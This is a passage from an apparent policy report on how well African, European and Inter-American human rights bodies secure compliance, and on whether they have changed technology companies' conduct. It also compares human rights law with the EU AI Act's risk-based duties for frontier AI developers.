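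The Commission has recently tried to fill the gap. On 5 December 2025 it announced an audit of its merits decisions from 1994 to December 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Conducts Audit of Unimplemented Decisions, Issues Recommendations to Facilitate Monitoring*. It published a list of decisions that need follow-up and a database of the recommendations in them. A second database covers recommendations from its country visits since 1987. The announcement gave no compliance rate. Two months earlier, according to the ACHPR communiqué, the commissioners had considered a baseline report on the same thirty years of decisions.

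Some of the missing information already exists. *Closing the Compliance Gap*, by REDRESS, which represents torture survivors, describes a panel on the subject at the October 2025 session. Speakers said that governments and campaigners often give useful updates in their statements to the Commission, but that the audit does not include them. *Making Human Rights Decisions Matter* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa (IHRDA), which litigates before the African bodies, estimates that more than 150 out of 300 decisions had not been implemented as of May 2025.

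Fewer than half of the states facing a complaint even send the Commission a response, according to its own Working Group on Communications, as quoted in IHRDA's *Oral Intervention on the Activity Report of the Working Group on Communications* (2026). In a case about a chatbot, the commissioners might therefore have to decide without knowing what the country's regulator had asked the developer or what the developer had answered. IHRDA says the lack of responses also contributes to long delays.

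Cost does not always explain why states fail to act. In a case against South Sudan, the African Commission recommended, among other things, that the government restore a complainant's nationality documents. This would take little money or administrative work, but South Sudan had not done it by May 2026.

States must also report to the African Commission every two years on how they apply the African Charter as a whole. The Commission's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) describes the status of this reporting in May 2026.

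| Position | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Up to date | 7 |
| Report under review | 5 |
| One report overdue | 10 |
| Two reports overdue | 6 |
| Three reports overdue | 2 |
| More than three reports overdue | 18 |
| Never reported | 6 |

The numbers had barely changed since October 2025. A state can clear a large backlog with one document, as Tunisia did when it submitted its tenth to eighteenth reports together. State reports would be the natural place for governments to explain what they have done about Resolution 473 and its demand for meaningful human control of AI. For now, too few governments submit them for the Commission to compare their policies.

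### The African Court: two cases fully implemented

States have carried out very few of the African Court's binding judgments in full. As of 11 November 2024, the court had found violations in 84 cases against ten states (African Court, 2024). Burkina Faso had fully implemented two of these judgments. The other 82 were still pending, 59 of them against Tanzania.

Burkina Faso paid the victims about 409,000 euros in compensation and also passed press laws in September 2015 to decriminalise defamation. Its prosecutors reopened a murder case, which led to three arrests. The change of government probably helped, because the new leaders had little reason to defend the record of the long-serving president, Blaise Compaoré. An uprising had driven him out less than a year before a transitional parliament passed the laws.

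Côte d'Ivoire's record matters more for AI. In the Abidjan waste case, the African Court ordered the government to amend its laws so that companies are legally responsible for how they handle toxic waste. A victim of a foreign AI product would want much the same kind of order. The Court also ordered a public account of how the state had used the money it received from Trafigura. Fourteen months after the judgment, the government had not changed the law, and both orders were still on the Court's list of pending measures. The government had filed some reports, but they lacked key information. Fourteen months is not long for a change in the law, and many European states take longer.

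The African Union's Executive Council is supposed to monitor the African Court's judgments. Ayeni (2025), in *Enhancing the implementation of decisions of the African Court*, reports that the Council has never taken enforcement action after a human rights body reported non-compliance, and that it seldom discusses such reports. The Court can ask a state for a report, let the applicant respond and hold a hearing if they disagree, but it seldom holds one. In an earlier study, Ayeni and a co-author scored how thoroughly African bodies monitor compliance with their decisions. The Court got 9 points out of 34 and the African Commission got 13. The Commission scored higher partly because it can question governments during its visits and its reviews of their periodic reports.

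### States that closed the door to individuals

Some governments have gone further and stopped their own people from suing them in the African Court. Of the 34 states that had ratified its protocol, only 12 ever made the declaration that allows such cases. Rwanda was the first to withdraw its declaration, in 2016. Tanzania followed three years later, Côte d'Ivoire and Benin both did so in 2020, and Tunisia withdrew in 2025. That left seven states with declarations in place in December 2025. According to Ayeni, cases from the five that withdrew make up more than 85 per cent of the Court's litigation.

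Several states withdrew after opposition politicians brought cases against them. Rwanda withdrew while the Court was considering a complaint by Victoire Ingabire, an imprisoned opposition leader. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew within days of orders in favour of Sébastien Ajavon and Guillaume Soro, prominent opponents of their respective presidents. A judgment about AI surveillance of an opposition party could easily anger a government as much, though one about an unsafe chatbot might anger it less.

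A withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not end cases already before the Court. The organisations behind the Abidjan waste case filed it in 2016, four years before Côte d'Ivoire withdrew. People harmed by a foreign AI model in Abidjan today would have to complain to the African Commission and hope that it referred the case to the Court.

### What the percentages measure

The figures for the three regions count different things, so they can't be used to rank the regions. Suppose a state loses a case about a chatbot that injured someone. It pays the victim and publishes the decision as ordered, but its parliament rejects the AI law that would prevent similar injuries. The table shows how each body would probably record this.

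| Body | Likely record |
|---|---|
| Committee of Ministers | Payment made; leading case still open |
| Inter-American Court | Case open, with one measure outstanding |
| Inter-American Commission | Partial compliance |
| African Court | Pending full implementation |

Counting only finished cases would give this state a score of zero everywhere, while counting individual orders would give it two out of three.

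The number of applicants per case also varies. In 2025 four European judgments against Turkey covered 2,557 applicants, and the Committee cannot close such a case until every applicant has received redress. A change in counting rules can also greatly affect the number of open cases. In 2017 the Committee began to close repetitive cases once the applicants had received redress, even if the leading case remained open. Open cases fell from 8,368 to 5,895 in a year, which the Council of Europe attributes to the new practice.

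The implementation rate also depends on which cases are counted. IHRDA reports that two of more than 250 African Court cases have been fully implemented, but its total appears to include every case the Court had finished, including many that states won. The Court's own total of 84 is a better basis because it includes only cases in which the Court found a violation. The rate is below 3 per cent with either total.

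Missing reports also distort the figures. IHRDA notes that African bodies formally list many decisions as unimplemented because nobody has told them otherwise, and that some governments have taken steps these bodies never heard about. In Europe, states have more reason to report, because they cannot get a case closed unless they do. But the governments that decide whether to close it have cases of their own, which may make them reluctant to set a very high standard for others.

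Despite all this, the difference in compliance between Europe and Africa is probably real. Most European governments at least answer and pay, while many African governments do neither. A precise ranking of the three systems, including where the Inter-American system belongs, would be much harder to defend.

### Paying compensation and changing the law

Comparing different orders within the same system avoids many of these problems. In Europe and the Americas, states tend to pay compensation sooner than they make structural changes. A finance ministry can pay a modest sum from its existing budget, but a new law needs a majority in parliament, and the companies it would regulate can lobby against it.

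The pattern is less clear in Africa. In November 2024, the only African Court order that Malawi had yet to carry out was to pay 209 million kwacha in compensation. According to IHRDA, victims in Guinea and Sierra Leone have waited years for court-ordered reparations. But Malawi amended its constitution to comply with another decision, and is still revising the affected laws.

For frontier AI, whether a state changes its law matters more than whether it pays compensation. All the compensation that the European Court awarded against the United Kingdom in 2025 came to less than 1.1 million euros. A government that wanted to keep a major developer in the country could easily pay that every year. If it left the law unchanged, it would face repetitive cases from other victims, but these take years to arrive and would probably cost little too.

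Britain has a good overall record, but Parliament does not always pass the law that a judgment seems to require. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court ruled that Britain could not deny the vote to all convicted prisoners. Parliament refused for years to change the law. The Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018, after the government agreed to let a small number of prisoners vote, mainly those on temporary release. The ban stayed in place for nearly all other prisoners.

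Administrative changes can also be enough to satisfy the Committee. In 2025 it closed a British case about police who had kept data on a peaceful campaigner, after the government had trained officers and added staff in some forces so that they would apply the existing safeguards properly. If the son of the hospital patient in the earlier example won his case, Britain might similarly offer new guidance and a larger budget for an existing regulator instead of an AI law. That could be adequate if the judgment concerned one ignored warning, but it would not create a licensing system.

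In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court found that Italy had failed to protect people living near a foundry in the Salerno area. It said Italy could make the plant safe for a residential area or move it. The authorities could use their legal powers or negotiate with the company. A government that lost a case about an AI developer might likewise comply by negotiating safety tests and fixes for the developer's model. This would be quicker than legislation and fairly practical because few companies develop frontier AI, but it would not prevent other developers from making the same mistake.

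Delay would remain a problem in any case. Of the 194 leading cases that the Committee of Ministers closed in 2025, 85 had been under supervision for more than five years, on top of the years they spent in court.

### Influence on states that did not lose the case

Sceptics think these records are enough to reject the project, because they see little point in spending a decade on a case if the government then pays a small sum and leaves the law unchanged. IHRDA, which wants the system to work, compares human rights decisions with commercial arbitration awards. Under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, the winner of a commercial arbitration can enforce the award through courts in other countries. No similar treaty covers decisions of human rights bodies. An AI company that won an arbitration against a government could therefore pursue that government's assets abroad, while a person injured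 by the company's product who won a human rights case would depend on the government's willingness to comply.

Other scholars think compliance is the wrong test. Howse and Teitel (2010) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that international law also matters because it influences how judges, officials and campaigners interpret their own law. A judgment that changes little in the country that lost may still have a considerable effect in other countries.

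*International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (Helfer and Voeten, 2014) matches the European Court's rulings on the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people with laws across the Council of Europe. It finds statistical evidence that a judgment against one country substantially raised the chance that others would change their policies. To allow for the general trend towards equality, it compares these policies with similar ones on which the Court had not ruled. The effect was especially large in countries with low public support for sexual minorities, provided that either national courts could strike down laws on the basis of the Court's precedents or the government was not opposed to equality.

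The most important result of *Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001) came in Argentina, which was not a party to the case, so a table of Peruvian compliance would miss it. The Inter-American Court held that Peru's amnesty laws for serious human rights violations had no legal effect. In 2005, Argentina's Supreme Court relied on the judgment when it struck down Argentina's own amnesty laws, which opened the way to hundreds of convictions for crimes under the military dictatorship. Peru passed another amnesty law in August 2025.

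How well these findings apply to AI is uncertain. A judge can end a discriminatory rule or an amnesty by refusing to apply it, but regulating a frontier developer requires new legislation and an agency with staff who can test models, which precedent cannot supply. Precedent would probably have more influence on narrower questions, such as whether a regulator may ignore a known fault or must give an injured person access to a company's records.

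Even recommendations to the United States have had some influence. After the Inter-American Commission decided Jessica Lenahan's case in 2011, Cincinnati and other American cities and counties passed resolutions recognising freedom from domestic violence as a human right, which they could do without federal permission. These resolutions are mostly symbolic, and a city council has little power over how a company trains a model. A recommendation on AI would have more practical effect if a state legislature took it up, especially in California, where several of the leading developers are based.

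## Whether these bodies have changed what technology companies do

Companies may carry on as before even when a government complies fully with a judgment, and they often change for reasons unrelated to human rights law. To credit a regional body with a change, we need to know what the body did, what a company then did differently and where, and whether the company would have done it anyway. No regional body is known to have changed how a frontier developer trains a model, so most of the evidence concerns social media and search engines.

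Treaties have the best record of changing what companies do, mostly because governments turned them into national laws that companies must obey. Several court rulings on search engines are consistent with Inter-American standards, but those rulings mainly spared the companies from having to change. The African Commission's work has led to no known change at any company.

### Police requests for user data

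The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires states to outlaw acts such as hacking and to give police powers to secure electronic evidence. The United States ratified it in 2006. The convention had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

Suppose police in Santiago want to know who is behind a Facebook account that sent death threats. The Chilean government can request the information from the US government through the formal procedure, mutual legal assistance, and the US government may then have to go to an American court. The convention's committee found in 2014 that replies usually took between six months and two years. The police can also write to the company directly. US law allows but does not require the company to give them subscriber information, such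 as a name or an internet address. *Study on Law Enforcement access to data from Multinational Service Providers* (Kunnapu and Vlahovic, 2022) calls this disclosure "entirely voluntary" and reports that the US authorities support it because it reduces their workload.

According to the Council of Europe's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020), the largest American providers explicitly consider whether a country is a party to the treaty when deciding how to respond to its requests. Chile told the Council of Europe that foreign internet companies had not responded to its requests before it joined in 2017, but that it afterwards received subscriber information from Facebook, Instagram, Uber, Google and Microsoft, among others. This is the clearest case of a regional body's treaty changing what American technology companies do in a particular country, although the evidence is Chile's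 own account, in a document written to illustrate the treaty's benefits.

The overall figures are harder to interpret. The table gives the Council of Europe's count of requests to Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and the share in which the companies disclosed data. The four countries it names all joined in 2014 or 2015.

| Requests from | 2014 | Disclosed | 2019 | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
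| Poland | 1,742 | 31% | 11,399 | 58% |
| Canada | 742 | 59% | 4,266 | 80% |
| Turkey | 8,016 | 70% | 9,740 | 62% |
| Luxembourg | 143 | 78% | 248 | 31% |
| All parties except the United States | 93,158 | 64% | 190,350 | 70% |
| United States | 64,591 | 77% | 136,101 | 84% |

The disclosure rate fell in two of the four countries, though it should have risen in all four if joining the treaty made companies much more cooperative. The rate for American police, whose legal position the treaty did not change, rose by about as much as the rate for everyone else. The 2019 total includes some newer members, such as Argentina and Chile, that the 2014 total leaves out. Together, these newer members sent fewer than 13,000 requests in 2019, so they explain little of the growth. India, which was not a party, sent Facebook almost 50,000 requests that year and received at least some data in more than half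 the cases.

Company policy also seems to matter more than treaty membership. The Council of Europe's *Criminal justice access to data in the cloud* (2016) found that in 2014 Google disclosed nothing to Hungary, which had been a party to the treaty for ten years, while Microsoft answered 83 per cent of Hungary's requests. In the Netherlands, also a party, Google answered 81 per cent and Yahoo none. The treaty probably helped countries like Chile, whose police the companies had been ignoring, but most of the growth would have happened without it.

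It is also debatable whether more disclosure is good for human rights. It helps the person who received the death threats, but a government can use the same procedure to identify a critic. The convention requires safeguards, and Kunnapu and Vlahovic note that companies sometimes consider human rights when deciding whether to disclose data. But the companies don't specify their criteria, so neither the police nor the user can predict what a company will decide.

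The Council of Europe has tried to give direct requests to companies a firmer legal basis through a second protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. In July 2026, *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register Verdragenbank, listed four: Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. Japan had opted out of the article on direct disclosure by companies. The United States, where most of the companies are, had signed but not ratified.

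The EU has moved faster. EU authorities' requests for electronic evidence to a sample of eight companies rose from 87,015 in 2018 to 303,289 in 2024, according to the *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) from Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Google and Meta received 82 per cent of the 2024 total. Agence Europe's *Electronic evidence an essential element in criminal investigations* reports a record success rate of 74 per cent, reached while disclosure was still largely voluntary. New EU rules due to apply from August 2026 let authorities in one member state send binding orders to a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Fines for ignoring an order can depend on a company's worldwide turnover, according to a law firm's client note, Squire Patton Boggs' *New Cross-border Obligations for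 Electronic Communications Providers in the EU* (2025).

Frontier developers already fall within this system, because they hold account details and conversations that police may want. Prosecutors in Lima could ask OpenAI who had used ChatGPT to plan a fraud. Handing over an account holder's name is a small burden for a company, and most companies welcome a legal basis for doing it. But developers would resist a treaty much more if it required them to delay a profitable model.

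### Data protection law

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on personal data, has had a deeper but less direct effect. It requires states to pass laws that make organisations collect data fairly, use it only for specified purposes, and let people see and correct what is held about them. Britain passed its first Data Protection Act in 1984 largely so that it could ratify the treaty, partly because businesses feared that other countries would otherwise stop sending data to Britain.

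The EU then built on the treaty. The preamble to its 1995 data protection directive states that the directive gives substance to the principles in Convention 108 and amplifies them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, and the Italian authority used it to make OpenAI change ChatGPT in 2023. This links a treaty drafted in Strasbourg to a change in a frontier developer's product, but the link is indirect, and the EU supplied the regulators and the fines. Sweden and the German state of Hesse had data protection laws before the treaty, so Europe would probably have developed similar rules without it.

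Eight countries outside Europe have joined Convention 108: Uruguay, Argentina and Mexico in Latin America, and Senegal, Mauritius, Tunisia, Cabo Verde and Morocco in Africa. Most of them already had a data protection law, often modelled on European ones. Argentina passed its law in 2000, nineteen years before it joined, and Senegal and Uruguay passed theirs in 2008. Joining may make these laws harder to repeal, but there is little evidence that it made any American company treat Argentines or Senegalese differently.

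Brazil is a useful comparison because it has not joined. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, give them a simpler way to object and exclude the data of people under 18.

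The Brazilian order took less than two months to change how Meta, a large AI developer, obtained its training data, and no regional body was involved. A month earlier, Meta had paused similar plans in the EU at the Irish regulator's request, and it went ahead there in 2025 with a revised objection form. In both places the company continued training, but under changed conditions. Brazil's data protection law borrows heavily from the GDPR, which built on Convention 108, so the Convention had some indirect influence in Brazil.

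### Judgments on comments, and a case that Google won

In January 2006 Delfi, a large Estonian news site, published an article about a ferry company that had damaged the ice roads to some islands. Readers left 185 comments, about twenty of which threatened or insulted the company's main shareholder. Delfi deleted the abusive comments six weeks later, on the day his lawyers complained. The Estonian courts still held it liable and ordered it to pay him the equivalent of 320 euros. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that holding Delfi liable did not violate its freedom of expression, because the site was a commercial publisher that had invited comments and some comments were plainly unlawful.

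Delfi changed how it moderated comments in 2009, a few months after losing in Estonia's Supreme Court and almost six years before the Grand Chamber's judgment. It set up a team of moderators and made people who had posted offensive comments accept its rules before they could post again. The Grand Chamber noted that Delfi had not had to change its business model, and said the case did not concern social media platforms that provide no content of their own.

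Many news sites restricted comments in the following years, but this is weak evidence of Delfi's wider influence. Reuters closed the comments on its news stories in 2014 and NPR did so in 2016, both mainly because they were worried about the quality of the discussion and the cost of moderating it. As an American broadcaster, NPR also had little reason to fear an Estonian precedent.

*Sanchez v. France* (2023) extended the reasoning to an individual. Julien Sanchez, a National Front politician standing for parliament in Nîmes, had not removed other people's hateful comments about Muslims from his public Facebook wall. A French appeal court fined him 3,000 euros, and the Grand Chamber found no violation. Facebook was not a party, and the ruling gave it no reason to change its practices. If anything, the ruling moved some responsibility for moderation from the platform to its users.

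Both judgments permit states to impose liability but do not require it. This permission could still matter for AI. If Germany made developers liable for defamatory statements by their chatbots, a developer might complain to the Strasbourg court that the law restricted free expression. *Delfi* would help Germany defend the law, at least where the company profited from the product and the statements were clearly unlawful. A country without such a law could ignore *Delfi*.

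Companies can also bring cases to the Court. From 2020 Russian authorities repeatedly fined Google for refusing to remove YouTube videos, including some supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and, later, some about the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 a Russian court based one fine on Google's turnover, which brought it to 7.2 billion roubles, then nearly 100 million dollars. Russian courts also imposed escalating penalties to make Google restore the channel of Tsargrad, a television station whose owner was under Western sanctions. In *Google v. Russia* (2025), the European Court found that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression and its right to a fair hearing.

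By then Google had stopped selling advertising in Russia and its Russian subsidiary had gone bankrupt, so the judgment did not change how the company operates there. It matters mainly for later disputes. If a government ordered a developer to make its chatbot repeat official claims about a war, the developer could cite the judgment. The developer could also try to use it against safety rules, by arguing that banning certain answers is censorship. That argument would be much weaker if the banned answers were instructions for making a nerve agent, because the Convention allows restrictions necessary for public safety.

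### Search engines in Latin America

María Belén Rodríguez, an Argentine model, discovered that searches for her name led to pornographic websites. Google also displayed small copies of her photographs without her permission. She sued Google and Yahoo. By 2008 Argentine judges had issued more than a hundred orders to search engines in cases like hers, brought by models and other celebrities, and Yahoo's Argentine site had suspended most results for Diego Maradona.

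The Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression had meanwhile been developing rules for such cases. In a 2011 joint declaration with the UN, OSCE and African rapporteurs, the rapporteur stated that companies which only provide technical services, such as search, should not be liable for other people's content unless they intervene in it or disobey a court order to remove it. The rapporteur developed this position in a 2013 report on the internet, and warned that companies facing liability would delete lawful material to be safe.

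In *Rodríguez v. Google* (2014), Argentina's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule, under which a search engine is liable only if it actually knows that content is unlawful and fails to act. A private complaint is enough to give it that knowledge if the content is obviously criminal, such as images of child abuse. In less obvious cases, including most claims about reputation, the notice must come from a judge or another competent authority. The Court relied on Article 13 of the American Convention, on free expression, and rejected Rodríguez's claim. Two judges would have held Google liable for showing photographs of her.

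The judgment mattered a great deal to Google because it let the company leave disputed links in place until a judge had examined them. The rapporteur's influence on the outcome is harder to measure. Spain had required actual knowledge since 2002, Chile's copyright law had required a court order since 2010, and Brazil had adopted a court-order rule for most content six months before the judgment. Argentina's judges could have reached the same result from those laws, though the Inter-American standards made it easier to present the rule as a human rights requirement rather than a favour to an industry.

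Later rulings differed on whether Google had to act. In 2015 Colombia's Constitutional Court, which also drew on the rapporteur's standards, heard a complaint from a woman who was never convicted but whose arrest a newspaper had reported. It ordered the newspaper to update the article and hide it from search engines, but declined to order Google to do anything. Two years later a panel of the same court ordered Google to delete an anonymous blog that accused a furniture seller of fraud. The full court annulled that decision in 2018 and ruled in 2019 that intermediaries are not responsible for what their users write. Argentina's Supreme Court followed *Rodríguez* in 2017, and in 2022 it refused to make Google remove links to old television footage of a public scandal.

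A company behaves differently when it loses a case itself, as the European record on the same question shows. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that people could ask Google to remove outdated links about them from searches for their names. Google put a request form online within about two weeks and received some 12,000 requests on the first day. The court is not a regional human rights body in the sense used here, but it relied partly on the rights to privacy and data protection.

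Brazil is under the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, but it has since moved away from the standard that the Inter-American Commission's rapporteur had promoted for over a decade. In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court held that the 2014 rule gave victims too little protection. Platforms can now be liable for much unlawful content if they leave it up after a private notice, even without a court order. They must also act on their own initiative against the worst material, such as incitement to terrorism. The old rule still applies to defamation.

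The *Rodríguez* rule may give frontier developers little protection, because it covers companies that point users to other people's words, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. If a chatbot falsely accuses a teacher of a crime, there may be no website to remove and no other author to sue. Latin American judges will have to decide whether to treat the developer as a publisher, and the rapporteur's older standards do not settle this.

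### Meta in Kenyan and Nigerian courts

The main Kenyan cases against Meta began with Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama. He sued both companies in 2022, alleging psychological injury, poor pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued Meta, Sama and a second contractor over mass redundancies. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it had no office in the country and did not employ the moderators. The employment court rejected that argument, as did the Court of Appeal in September 2024.

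A third case concerns Facebook's recommendation system. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts named him and called for violence. Meareg, together with a researcher and a Kenyan constitutional rights group, accuses Meta of promoting hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. They want it to change its algorithm, employ more moderators and create a compensation fund of about 1.6 billion dollars. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case.

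African Charter standards seem to have played little part in these results. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law, so lawyers can cite the Charter. But the constitution also has its own bill of rights, which binds "all persons", including companies. Claimants who can rely on that have little need for the African Commission's more contested argument that companies have duties under the Charter.

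It is also unclear how much Meta has changed. Sama gave up content moderation in early 2023, and Meta moved the work to another contractor. Journalists later found moderators doing similar work in Ghana, where some reported similar injuries. None of the three Kenyan cases appears to have reached a final judgment on the merits. So far they have established that an American platform can be sued in Nairobi, which may do more for people harmed by AI than a recommendation to the Kenyan government.

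In 2021 and 2022 Sama's workers in Kenya also labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. *Time* reported that they took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour. In 2023 some of them asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. If the courts hold Meta responsible for its contractor's workers, lawyers could argue that AI companies are likewise responsible for the contract workers who prepare their training data.

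In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer protection regulator fined Meta 220 million dollars over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy, after an investigation of more than three years. The regulator found that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and offered them weaker choices than it offered Europeans. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and ordered Meta to give users back control over how it shared their data. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it did not. Later that year, Meta settled a separate case with Nigeria's data protection commission.

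The Nigerian regulator's fine against Meta was about 380 times the annual sum that the African Commission says it needs. The regulator relied on national consumer and data protection rules, and needed no regional judgment or resolution. The size of the fine does not prove that users are better protected, and Meta's changes to WhatsApp in Nigeria are harder to establish than the amount. Still, the regulator could issue orders to the company and penalize it for disobeying them, which none of the regional bodies can do.

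The clearest use of the African Charter in a dispute involving a platform also comes from Nigeria. In June 2021 the government blocked Twitter after the company deleted a post by President Buhari. The court of ECOWAS, the organisation of West African states, ruled in July 2022 that the ban had violated the Charter's article on free expression. The government had lifted the ban six months earlier, after announcing that Twitter had agreed to open a local office and pay Nigerian taxes, so any concession Twitter made was a response to the ban rather than the judgment.

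### Direct dealings with companies

The Council of Europe has had a formal partnership with technology companies since November 2017, when its Secretary General exchanged letters with eight companies and six industry associations. Its *Assessing challenges* lists 27 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Companies that partner with the Council of Europe can sit in on committees that draft standards, contribute experts to studies and organise joint events. In return, the Council of Europe offers them better public trust, access to governments and early warning of legal problems. It credits the partnership with a "pivotal" role in shaping the Framework Convention, which is mostly evidence of companies' influence on the Council of Europe. A drafting committee needs people who know how the technology works, but it also needs some distance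 from firms that would prefer lighter duties. The cooperation the Council of Europe describes includes no targets for companies and no penalties for falling short, and its examples are reports and joint activities, not changes to a product.

In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement in Strasbourg with Microsoft, one of its partners. *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) describes it as covering AI and responsible technological development. Its stated purpose is to establish a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

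Microsoft was an obvious choice because it had been a partner since the scheme began and had helped to fund one of the Council of Europe's cybercrime projects, alongside governments such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The agreement is only two months old, so it is too early to judge its effects. Convincing evidence of an effect would be something Microsoft did not do before, such as applying HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, to a new model and publishing the findings. Conferences and training sessions would be much weaker evidence, since the partnership already provided for them.

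The African Commission has no comparable relationship with companies. Its Resolution 630 on fact-checking set out what platforms should do, and Ainembabazi, writing for the digital rights group CIPESA, expected companies to help draft the guidelines that would follow. Topsy-Sonoo, the Commission's rapporteur on free expression, reports online meetings about the drafts between November 2025 and May 2026. Her letters of appeal in that period went to governments, and some replied, including Egypt and Algeria. No company is known to have publicly answered the resolution or changed a policy because of it.

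Meta's January 2025 announcement ended its fact-checking programme only in the United States, so its African partners could have kept their contracts without pressure from the African Commission. Continued fact-checking in Africa would therefore not show that the Commission's resolution had worked. A better test would be whether Meta consults the Commission, or publishes a human rights assessment, before it makes such a change in an African country.

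### What developers' own policies cite

Several frontier developers have promised to respect human rights, and nearly all of them refer only to UN texts. Google's statement commits the company to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties that implement it and the UN Guiding Principles. Under its 2021 policy, Meta may also use two regional instruments, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights. The policy does not mention the European Convention or the African Charter.

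Meta's conduct suggests that such a reference does not constrain it much. The policy was in force in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. Three months later its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, criticised the announcement as hasty and noted that Meta had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment.

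Companies report more dependably when a statute requires it. A Microsoft statement on forced labour and other abuses in its supply chains lists the British, Australian, Canadian and Norwegian laws under which it is published, and an annex shows which part meets each legal requirement. Norway's law drew on the UN Guiding Principles, so soft law also had some influence here, once a parliament made it compulsory.

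The documents that govern dangerous capabilities are mostly separate from these human rights policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets out what the company will do if a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks are organised around capabilities and safeguards, with no visible role for human rights treaties. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, calls human rights paramount to the company's mission but does not tie this to a particular treaty.

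Anthropic has gone furthest in using a human rights text in training itself. The "constitution" of principles it published for its Claude models in 2023 drew partly on the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. During training, a model compared two possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as supporting freedom and equality, and Anthropic used those choices to train Claude. Anthropic did this voluntarily, and it chose the Universal Declaration over any of the regional treaties. It said it had wanted a source with broad international support, which a treaty for one region cannot easily have.

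## What human rights law adds to risk-based rules

Most of the rules frontier developers must now follow come from risk management. A risk-based framework sets duties according to how likely and how severe a system's harms are, just as a chemical plant faces stricter safety rules than a bakery. Human rights law starts from the people a system may harm and what governments owe them. The two often call for the same precautions, such as testing a model before release, so human rights law adds something only where they differ.

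### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The assessment must cover risks from developing, selling and using the model.

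Two of the Act's definitions refer to fundamental rights, the usual EU term for human rights. A risk can count as systemic because of its foreseeable effects on fundamental rights, but only if those effects can spread on a large scale. A breach of EU laws that protect those rights can count as a serious incident.

In July 2025 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, completed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers may comply in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office's enforcement powers have covered new models since August 2026 and will extend to older ones in August 2027,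 according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that states which levels of risk it will accept. It then identifies and analyses a model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists releases and large training runs among the decisions that require these steps. The code therefore covers more of the training process than anything the regional human rights bodies have produced.

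The code names five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but signatories must always assess four specific risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), this was a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention given to others, such as risks to rights. The description of the four risks mentions fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. A signatory must therefore always check whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, but has much more freedom to decide whether the model's effects on privacy amount to a systemic risk.

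### The postponed duties for high-risk systems

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment devoted to fundamental rights from some organisations that use high-risk AI systems, but not from model developers. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. These organisations must describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

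Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, so the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) is too broad in describing it as mandatory for most users of high-risk systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives a narrower and more accurate account, and adds that Article 27 does not cover every cloud contract or partnership between companies over a model.

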